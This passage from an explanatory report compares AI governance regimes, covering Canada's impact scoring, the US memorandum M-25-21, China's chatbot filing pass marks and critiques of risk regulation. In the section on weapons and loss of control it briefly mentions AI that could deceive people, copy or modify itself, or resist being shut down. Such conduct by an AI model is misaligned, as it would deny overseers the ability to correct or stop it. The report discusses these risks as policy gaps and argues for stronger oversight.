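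The step from level II to level III matters most for the hiring program. At level III, the department's most senior official must approve the program, and a person must make the final decision. That arguably includes decisions on the 1,600 of 2,000 applicants whom the program rejects. Reading each of their applications for five minutes would take about 133 hours. At level II, the program could reject all 1,600 without human review or a senior official's approval.

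### Is the discount justified?

The main argument for the deduction is that safeguards reduce risk, and departments have more reason to add them early if doing so can lower their score. The deduction is also too small to move a system with a raw score of 90% out of level IV, however good its safeguards are.

However, the deduction applies to the whole score, whatever the safeguards protect against. Removing names from stored data protects privacy, but it doesn't make it safer to reject people without reading their applications. Some questions also give points for things that departments have to do anyway, such as offering a way to challenge decisions. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 and qualify.

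A department gets no deduction with 61 points for safeguards and the full deduction with 62, so one extra point could remove the requirement for a human decision.

Under the Secretariat's own guidance, carrying out the measures required at a given level "does not alter the impact level". This makes sense, because a system that has human review still needs it. The same reasoning should apply to the safeguards in the questionnaire. The raw score could set the level, which would keep the hiring program in level III, and the official who approves the system could use the safeguard score to decide whether to go ahead.

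A less visible way to lower the score may do more damage. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it gives departments a lower score for knowing less. If the developer of the hiring program refused to describe its training data, and the department's raw score were 12 points lower as a result, the total would fall from 95 to 83, or 49%. The program would then reach level II with no safeguards. The department could fill such gaps in the second assessment, before launch, but doing so could only raise its score.

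### Published and missing assessments

The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes assessments of systems for disability benefits, work permits and passports. Anyone can read and dispute the answers, whereas under Colorado's repealed law, private firms' assessments would have stayed in the firms' own files. A 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* document from the Government of Canada covers machine learning used to manage the employment insurance workload. The system scored 30 points, which put it in level I, so it needed no peer review or notice to claimants. A claimants' group that thought this too lenient could look for the answers that kept the score low.

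The portal omits systems that departments never assessed. AI Today's *Hill Times*, a digest of an April 2026 newspaper analysis, put the number still needing an assessment in the hundreds, two months before the deadline for older systems. That figure is second-hand and rough, but the government has had trouble listing its own systems. Officials assembled the first version of a federal AI register, published in 2025, partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. Even a complete register wouldn't give a compliance rate by itself, because many AI systems don't need an assessment and some of the systems that need one don't use AI.

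In its reviews of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has acknowledged problems. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discussed peer review and the timing of publication. A later presentation, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed ways to "increase and verify departmental compliance", including a signed report to the Secretariat. This suggests that the Secretariat had mostly been taking departments at their word. The accuracy of the published answers is hard to judge without checking them against the systems themselves.

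The 2023 directive lets the Treasury Board respond to non-compliance with any measure against institutions or individuals that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. It sets no fine and doesn't order departments to switch off a system that lacks an assessment. The 2024 draft would have removed the section on consequences. The Secretariat, which is itself part of the government, oversees compliance.

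### The US memorandum

The US government classifies its own AI systems as either "high-impact" or not, rather than scoring them with a questionnaire. The classification comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That shared origin helps explain why an administration that promised to remove barriers to AI kept impact assessments.

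AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, job, safety or access to services. OMB lists uses it presumes are high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect the real world before deploying it. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can submit queries and study the outputs. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers:

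- the system's purpose and expected benefits, compared with the agency's existing process;
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harmful ones;
- costs and expected savings;
- a schedule for reassessment;
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

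New York City's audits don't include the comparison with the existing process. But agencies don't have to publish the assessment, and the reviewer works for the same agency as the developers. Canada's directive is stronger on both publication and reviewer independence, at least from level II upwards.

M-25-21 is stricter than the Canadian directive about noncompliance. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Unlike the Canadian directive, M-25-21 exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's chief AI officer.

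### Deadlines, reclassification and waivers

Agencies' compliance was uneven from the start. They were supposed to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, and around then FedScoop, a federal technology news site, found roughly 20 plans across 22 agencies. After the April 2026 deadline, it asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reported that the Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among those lagging.

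The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to work out when during a purchase they should assess risks and impacts, which may explain some of the delay.

Reclassifying a use may be a fair correction or a way to avoid the work required for high-impact AI. Hiring shows how much discretion agencies have. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This advice is consistent with OMB's presumption only if a person, rather than the program, provides the principal basis for the decision. A program that rejects four fifths of applicants on its score alone should still count as high-impact, but an agency could argue that its program doesn't if staff glance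 at each score before agreeing with it.

Staff cuts make that glance more likely to be short. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Canada plans to cut about 40,000 public service positions, according to The Button Newsletter, so its departments may also find it harder to provide the human decisions that level III requires.

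An agency's chief AI officer can waive OMB's required practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state that it has none. The National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. This plan does not show how many waivers agencies have granted.

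The US Department of Homeland Security's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. This power alarmed the experts interviewed for FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). A Canadian department that wants an exception has to apply to a review board that serves the whole government.

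## China's safety tests and filing for generative AI

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file safety test results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Among other things, the company has to show that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a sample of test questions are safe by the Chinese government's definition. In Canada, by contrast, a high score brings stricter safeguards, but no score counts as a fail.

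### From self-assessment to listing

The company goes through four steps:

1. It assesses its training data, model and safeguards, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes a report.
2. It files the report and supporting documents with the CAC's local office.
3. Officials review the file and test the chatbot with questions of their own.
4. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the chatbot to a public list and gives it a filing number, which the company must display.

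China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets the requirements for the report in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The company marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches its evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager who checked the assessment's legality must all sign, which makes it hard for them to claim ignorance later.

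Article 17 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA), which seven government bodies issued together, requires an assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Mondaq). These usually include chatbots open to everyone. The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (AGORA), would have required anyone offering generative AI to the public to submit an assessment first.

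The Measures don't cover research or software that a company uses only internally, so an employer could score job applicants with the hiring program without filing it. A recruitment website that offered the public a CV-writing chatbot built on a model another company had already filed would only have to register with the CAC's local office.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes earlier rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on synthetic media from 2023. Both require companies to file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion, so a chatbot's provider often has to make that filing too.

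China's filing for generative AI works much more like a licence, although Chinese law distinguishes the two and a filing in principle only informs the authorities. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down services that haven't completed the filing, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service. Companies that want millions of users need the app stores, so they can't avoid this check, though a small website might go unnoticed for a while.

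### The pass marks

TC260-003 became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the standard. Its full text is in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
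|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to safety questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Answers to safety questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

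The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and most of these figures are in an annex labelled "for reference", though the main text also requires the 90% mark for answers. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the standard exists partly to support filing, and a company that ignored the annex would have to convince officials some other way.

Companies also have to check each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of a sample from a website is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use that website at all.

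A chatbot that refused every question would never give a dangerous answer, but it would fail the second refusal test, which allows it to refuse no more than 15 questions out of 300. These questions cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a provider can't pass by training the model to avoid every sensitive subject.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't meet it by filtering out bad answers before users see them.

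### The 31 risks

An answer counts as safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The company draws its sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
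| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

The company may distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. If its model is weak on privacy but never says anything subversive, the company can raise the model's average by making all 870 about subversion.

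The test for gender discrimination checks for discriminatory content and does not compare how the model treats men and women. A model could refuse to write that women make bad engineers and still give women's CVs lower scores. New York City's audit might detect the difference in scores.

### How far chance can move the score

Suppose a model would answer exactly 90% of a very large bank of questions safely. The 95% margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 is:

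**1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019**

The measured rate will therefore usually fall within about 1.9 percentage points of the true rate of 90%, and the model would pass slightly more than half the time. A model with a true rate of 92% would fail less than 1% of the time, so a careful company would aim a little above the pass mark.

A model with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it has about a one in six chance of passing. If the company draws five separate samples and reports only the best, that chance rises to about 60%. The standard doesn't require companies to report failed attempts, whereas the technical file under the EU AI Act must contain every test report.

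If the bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it, and the margin of error for the model's score on the whole bank shrinks to about 1.3 points. But users can ask far more than those 2,000 questions, so even a precise score on the bank may poorly predict how the model responds after launch.

A larger problem is that the pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on endangering someone's health, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 10. A chatbot could give dangerous advice in all 10 answers and still score 99%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn against such pooling in their own audits, and compute leaks separately for each type of personal data so that the worst one isn't hidden in an average. The Chinese standard could likewise set a pass mark for each risk, although it would need more than 10 questions on each.

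### When the company writes the questions

The company writes the question bank, runs the test and decides which answers are safe. The standard sets the number of questions on each risk but not their difficulty. For example, a company could ask whether it is acceptable to discriminate against older workers, which almost any chatbot will answer correctly. Asking the chatbot to write a job advertisement that discourages older people without mentioning age would be a harder test.

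The model may also have seen the test questions before. The standard lists safety measures that companies can take during training, including using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It doesn't require the final test to use new questions, so a model may score well without having learned to answer unfamiliar questions safely.

A pass therefore shows that the company has built a large set of questions covering every listed risk and trained a model that handles most of the questions. This is some evidence of safety work, since a company that had done none would probably fail. But a pass doesn't show how the model would respond to a determined user with different questions. A buyer also can't conclude that a model scoring 97% is safer than a competitor's scoring 93%, because each company writes its own questions.

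The officials' own tests are an important check on this because the company can't choose the questions. But the CAC publishes neither the questions nor the scores, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

Under the standard, companies should repeat their in-house assessment after important updates to a filed model. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings, although companies must have updated far more models. Most updates probably reach the public without another official test.

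### Weapons and loss of control

TC260's 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Companies could still test a model with a question about growing a dangerous virus, under the category of content that the law prohibits, but they don't have to. By contrast, the EU code of practice requires companies to assess the risks of weapons and loss of control, but it sets no shared pass mark.

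China addresses these dangers mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in 2024. The framework is guidance and sets no pass marks. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, covers AI's potential to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It recommends more than 30 measures across a system's life, including a way to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

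TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. The new version puts more weight on grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described a combination of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safeguards work.

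Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China, runs its own tests of frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The filing test puts little pressure on companies to improve safety against loss of control, because a model can pass without anyone checking whether it would resist being shut down. In September the newsletter reported that the regulator had itself drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology.

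### Filings and enforcement in 2026

Companies completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of registered applications built on filed models rose from 435 to 955 in the first ten months of 2026.

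The number of filings has grown unevenly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), 48 services completed their filing in January and February, compared with 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. Companies may have become better at preparing, or officials may be spending less time on each service. The CAC doesn't list services that it rejected or that companies withdrew, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

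Much of the enforcement that authorities publicise concerns how people use AI after launch. In February 2026 the CAC acted against accounts that spread unlabelled AI-generated falsehoods, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The vendor Tech Jack Solutions reports that the CAC penalised 13,421 accounts and deleted more than 543,000 items. In late 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator ran a separate campaign aimed at generative AI companies, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The most serious case that Chambers describes is the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service that generated pornographic content.

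New rules also require AI companion services that reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, to undergo a security assessment by the CAC. The final rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same update describes a standards body's 90-page report on AI agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the government to stronger AI risk monitoring and assessment and could support further rules, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests.

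### Are fixed pass marks a good idea?

Because the pass mark is fixed, a Chinese developer knows in advance that 900 safe answers out of 1,000 is a pass and 899 is a fail. A European developer can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept a selection ratio of 0.8 as "appropriate". Chinese officials can also repeat the test and compare their result with the company's. A Chinese company can't respond to a bad score by raising its own risk tolerance, as it could under NIST's framework.

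The pass rate is less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide which answers are safe. Under the Chinese standard, an answer that harms the national image is unsafe. A truthful account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would almost certainly count against a model, so on questions about China's politics and history, a higher pass rate can mean a less honest chatbot. In its introduction to the translated 2024 document, CSET says that some of the risks, such as copyright infringement, are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on China's politics and history are specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

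At least 400 of the test's 2,000 questions concern socialist core values. This category covers political content as well as terrorism and pornography, which many countries would also want to test. Only 20 questions have to deal with endangering people's health.

CSET also doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. Companies that write their own test questions have little reason to make them difficult when they are under pressure to launch quickly.

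A country that rejected China's censorship could still set fixed pass marks. It could test for harms that its own laws recognise, have an independent body write the questions and keep them secret, and require a pass on each harm separately. It would still have to decide how many dangerous answers to allow, and a 90% pass mark might be far too low for questions about suicide or drug doses.

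## What the frameworks share, where they differ and why they converge

China sets a fixed pass mark. Most other frameworks also call for a risk assessment, tests and documents, but they let the organisation decide which results are good enough. The table compares the frameworks described so far and adds South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026.

| Framework | Risks assessed | Tests and pass mark | Documents and their readers | Who checks | Sanction |
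|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | Good and bad effects of a system | Metrics the organisation picks; no mark | Internal records; residual risks for buyers and users | Nobody | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks to the company, individuals and society | Error rates the company sets | Internal records | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
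| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Thresholds the provider sets before testing | Technical file for authorities; instructions for users | Usually the provider; a notified body for some systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from sale |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including four compulsory ones | Capability tiers the provider defines | Framework and Model Report for the AI Office | The provider, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | Same fines under the Act; recall |
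| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Published framework and reports; summaries for the state | Nobody routinely (Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Discrimination in important decisions | The company's own metrics; no mark | Yearly assessment, for the attorney general on demand | The company | Lawsuit by the attorney general |
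| New York City's Local Law 144 | None beyond the audit | Selection rates by sex and race; no mark | Summary on the employer's website | An independent auditor | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| Canada's directive | Scored questionnaire on effects, data and design | Bias; no mark | Published answers | The department; peer reviewers from level II | No fine |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Realistic conditions; no mark | Internal assessment; published summaries of waivers | A reviewer in the same agency | The agency must stop using the system |
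| China's generative AI standard | 31 listed risks | At least 90% of answers safe, among other marks | Report for the regulator | The company or a firm it hires, then officials | No listing; removal of the service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety and basic rights | No set test or mark | Records of safety measures | The company; the science ministry can investigate | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

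South Korea's Act classifies hiring and lending as "high-impact" uses. The developer of the hiring program would need a risk management plan and records of its safety measures, but would only have to make an effort to assess how the program affects people's basic rights. Companies that train the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

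### Who sets the mark, who checks and what comes before release

Only China's standard sets a numerical threshold that a system has to meet. Under most of the other frameworks, the company or agency that wants to sell or use the system also decides how much risk is acceptable, although EU authorities can overrule that decision later.

The same product can face very different checks. In New York, an independent auditor would have to test a hiring program, while in the EU its own developer could assess it.

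Outsiders can block a system before release or first use in only a few cases. China's regulator can refuse to list a chatbot, Canada's Treasury Board has to approve level IV systems, and EU notified bodies can turn down certain biometric systems and products. Employers in New York need an audit before they use a system, while developers in California only have to publish their report by the day of release.

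A framework can be strict on one of these points and lax on another. New York requires an independent auditor but does not require the audit to reach any particular result. Companies in China must achieve a set result, but they may write most of the test questions themselves.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch among 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU. They conclude that these jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen had provisions on at least three of four subjects: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required the companies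 that build the models to evaluate them.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in 24 countries, based on public information up to the end of August. Most were better prepared in setting up institutions than in evaluating systems or verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how a system is deployed and what it may do.

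### Counting what frameworks recommend

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. These are some of the groups:

| Kind of measure | Measures | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 9 |
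| Risk disclosure | 44 | 11 |
| System documentation | 37 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Protections against conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |

Testing, risk management and system documentation make up 35% of the measures. But two long documents, NIST's Generative AI Profile and a UK government guide, supplied 45% of all the measures, while California's SB 1047 supplied ten. A guide can make twenty suggestions to cover what a bill requires in one clause, so counting the documents that include each type of measure is fairer than counting measures. By that count, system documentation is slightly less common than incident reporting.

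The sample is also narrow. Saeri and colleagues chose documents they considered foundational and widely discussed, without a systematic search, and used only documents in English. Most of the advice concerns developers of frontier models, and a list of what developers should do was unlikely to include licensing because developers can't license themselves. None of the 13 documents was a law in force, and the set includes a draft of the EU code and the vetoed SB 1047. Saeri and colleagues warn that a measure's frequency doesn't show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it.

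Similar wording can also hide different practices. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but some don't define it and the others define it in different ways. In an earlier survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", more than for any other practice.

### The AGORA archive

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a much larger collection with a different bias, since most of its documents are American. It held more than 330 laws, policies and similar documents at its launch (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, 2024), and researchers had classified over 1,000 by April 2026 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

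The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related enactments by the US Congress between January 2020 and March 2025. Evaluations were among the most common provisions, along with government studies and funding. The evaluations were usually impact assessments or conformity assessments, and requirements for how well a system must perform were rare.

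This is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears. Most of the enactments come from defence bills, and one "impact assessment" is a duty on the US Coast Guard to report how unmanned vessels and satellite tracking affect its missions. That has little in common with an employer studying how a program treats job applicants.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify the AGORA documents by the risks and sectors they cover. According to CSET, researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, and a fuller validation is still under way. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these classifications to examine 684 proposed and enacted federal documents. Most documents that mention a given risk cover it in a few sentences at most.

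AGORA also typically leaves out laws that are not specific to AI, even when they apply to it. A researcher who searches it for ways to deal with biased hiring software will find impact assessments more easily than ordinary discrimination law. The archive may therefore make the three techniques look more dominant than they are.

### Borrowing and low political cost

Frameworks may resemble one another partly because their drafters borrowed from the same sources. Kaminski traces the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act to product safety law and to a British approach that began with the Hampton Report of 2005, which told regulators to concentrate on the riskiest businesses. NIST adapted its AI framework from its cybersecurity framework, which drew on how companies manage internal risks. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing AI in their sample had mandates that predate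 general-purpose AI. An agency that already reviews privacy assessments will probably find it easiest to ask for another assessment.

Technical standards spread the same methods further. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy experts and officials. Participants said standards help consolidate approaches because countries and companies can adopt a widely accepted one instead of writing their own. They also warned that harmonisation can gradually weaken requirements to the minimum everyone will accept, and some said that civil society groups and small organisations have trouble taking part in ISO's work.

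The techniques are also politically easy to adopt. A legislature can require an assessment without banning anyone's product or deciding how much bias is too much. Companies may find documentation requirements easier to accept than changes to their models. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Others reply that much of the EU code applies to the model itself, so a company that follows it for Europe will tend to follow it everywhere.

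These explanations don't show that the techniques work. Legislators can just as easily copy a bad rule, and a requirement may meet little resistance because it changes very little.

### The argument for the three techniques

A better argument for risk assessment, testing and documentation combines several reasons, most of which Kaminski collects from other scholars:

1. People harmed by AI often can't trace the harm to its cause afterwards, so someone should look for problems beforehand.
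2. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so developers should do much of this work.
3. AI has too many uses for a law to list every danger, so the law should prescribe a method.
4. A risk assessment shows what to test, test results improve the assessment, and documents let other people check both.

Kaminski often finds such arguments convincing, and she doesn't want regulators to abandon risk regulation. She objects that they have adopted it without dealing with its known weaknesses. She wrote in 2023, before the EU finished its AI Act, but most of her criticisms still apply.

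### Tracing harm afterwards

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Kaminski argues that blaming one driver leaves out most of what went wrong. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, and the software never identified Herzberg as a person. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking, which avoided the crash in 17 of 20 later tests by Volvo. A proper assessment of the car, the driver and the working conditions could have found these problems before the crash.

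But investigators did uncover all this after the crash. Harm is much harder to trace when it is spread thinly over many people, as with the 40 or so women the hiring program wrongly rejected among 840. At least for tracing, the case for checking systems beforehand is therefore stronger with biased scores than with crashes.

Good documentation also weakens the claim that nobody can trace the harm. If the developer keeps every test report and the employer keeps every score, a court is much more likely to find out what happened. Once those records exist, the difficulty of tracing harm is a poor reason to rely on assessments instead of lawsuits, though it is still a good reason to require the records.

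### What developers know and what they want

Few people dispute that developers know their own systems best. They should therefore share what they know, but that knowledge does not justify letting them decide which risks are acceptable. The developer of the hiring program, for example, knows how it scores women, but would also lose the most money if the program had to be withdrawn.

Kaminski expects that much of what companies do under AI risk rules will stay internal, and doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside scrutiny. She also warns of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture is more likely when officials depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible. If companies run all the tests, officials may never learn enough to question them.

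Defenders of internal assessment argue that it encourages candour and protects trade secrets. As a compromise, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2022, would have let companies keep their full assessments private while the Federal Trade Commission published an annual report and a database with selected information from companies' summaries. This would have helped researchers and journalists compare companies, but they couldn't have checked whether a summary was accurate without access to the full assessment or the system.

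### One method for many uses

Kaminski's case studies of self-driving cars, hiring software and health care support a common method, because she finds similar faults in all three, such as unrepresentative training data and badly designed cooperation between people and machines. A developer in any of these fields could usefully check whether the training data represent the people the system serves and whether a tired employee would notice a mistake.

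The drawback is that the requirements are vague, so someone still has to turn a word like "appropriate" into a number. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and concluded that rules on risk assessment specify its structure in detail but give organisations too little practical guidance.

That person may be making a political decision that looks like a technical one. Wendy Wagner, a law professor who studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, calls this the "science charade". In one of Kaminski's examples, US regulators had to judge the danger of carcinogens in food from animal experiments, and chose a factor of 100 to convert the results to people. The factor looked scientific, but it also reflected a judgement about how cautious to be. A minimum selection ratio of 0.8 for hiring software would likewise look technical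 but partly reflect a judgement.

A published number is easier to challenge than a vague word. A women's group can object to 0.8 and campaign for 0.9, but it can't do much with "appropriate". So the problem is less the number itself than who chooses it and whether they explain why. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed on whether standards bodies should write human rights requirements into technical standards. One argued that standards get their strength from not being political, while the counterargument was that the people who write them must pay attention to human rights and constitutional commitments. If standards bodies shouldn't make such choices, a legislature or regulator will have to make them openly.

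Wagner also found long delays where laws required agencies to base decisions on science, because experts kept looking for a technical answer to a policy question. The same problem may partly explain the EU's long wait for harmonised standards.

### Harms that tests can't measure

The three techniques support one another in the hiring example, where a suspicion about women's scores led to the trial and the result went on file. But if nobody thinks of a risk, nobody tests for it, and the file can still look complete. Some laws require only part of the sequence. New York City requires a test without a wider risk assessment, and California requires frontier developers to publish documents but doesn't specify any test.

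Kaminski's central objection concerns harms that can't be quantified. For example, an applicant might reasonably object to being judged by a program at all, even if it treats men and women equally, and no selection ratio would measure that. Kaminski also cites criticism of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk. Leaving a risk out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero.

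Rare failures are also difficult to measure. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake. The 95% upper limit for its true failure rate is then:

**1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003**

That is about 3 in 1,000, so the chatbot could still make as many as about 3,000 dangerous mistakes in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask. Kaminski adds that complex systems are more prone than simple ones to rare but enormous failures, which a test of ordinary cases is especially likely to miss.

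A risk assessment doesn't have to be numerical. NIST tells organisations to list risks they can't measure, and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment can describe a harm in words. Measuring some harms is also better than measuring none, since without the trial nobody would have known about the gap between men and women. But a written description rarely gives an inspector clear grounds to fail a company, so rules against the harms that are hardest to measure will usually be the hardest to enforce.

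### The assumption that the system will be used

Kaminski's broadest criticism is that risk regulation tends to treat a technology as something to fix and then use. She discusses NarxCare, software that helps doctors and pharmacists judge whether a patient might misuse opioids. It can flag people for visiting several doctors, including cancer patients who need several specialists. Doctors can officially overrule the software, but most states require them to consult prescription databases and screening tools or risk losing their licences. Few critics want to abolish such monitoring, although a law professor Kaminski cites found no scientific indication that it reduces overdose deaths.

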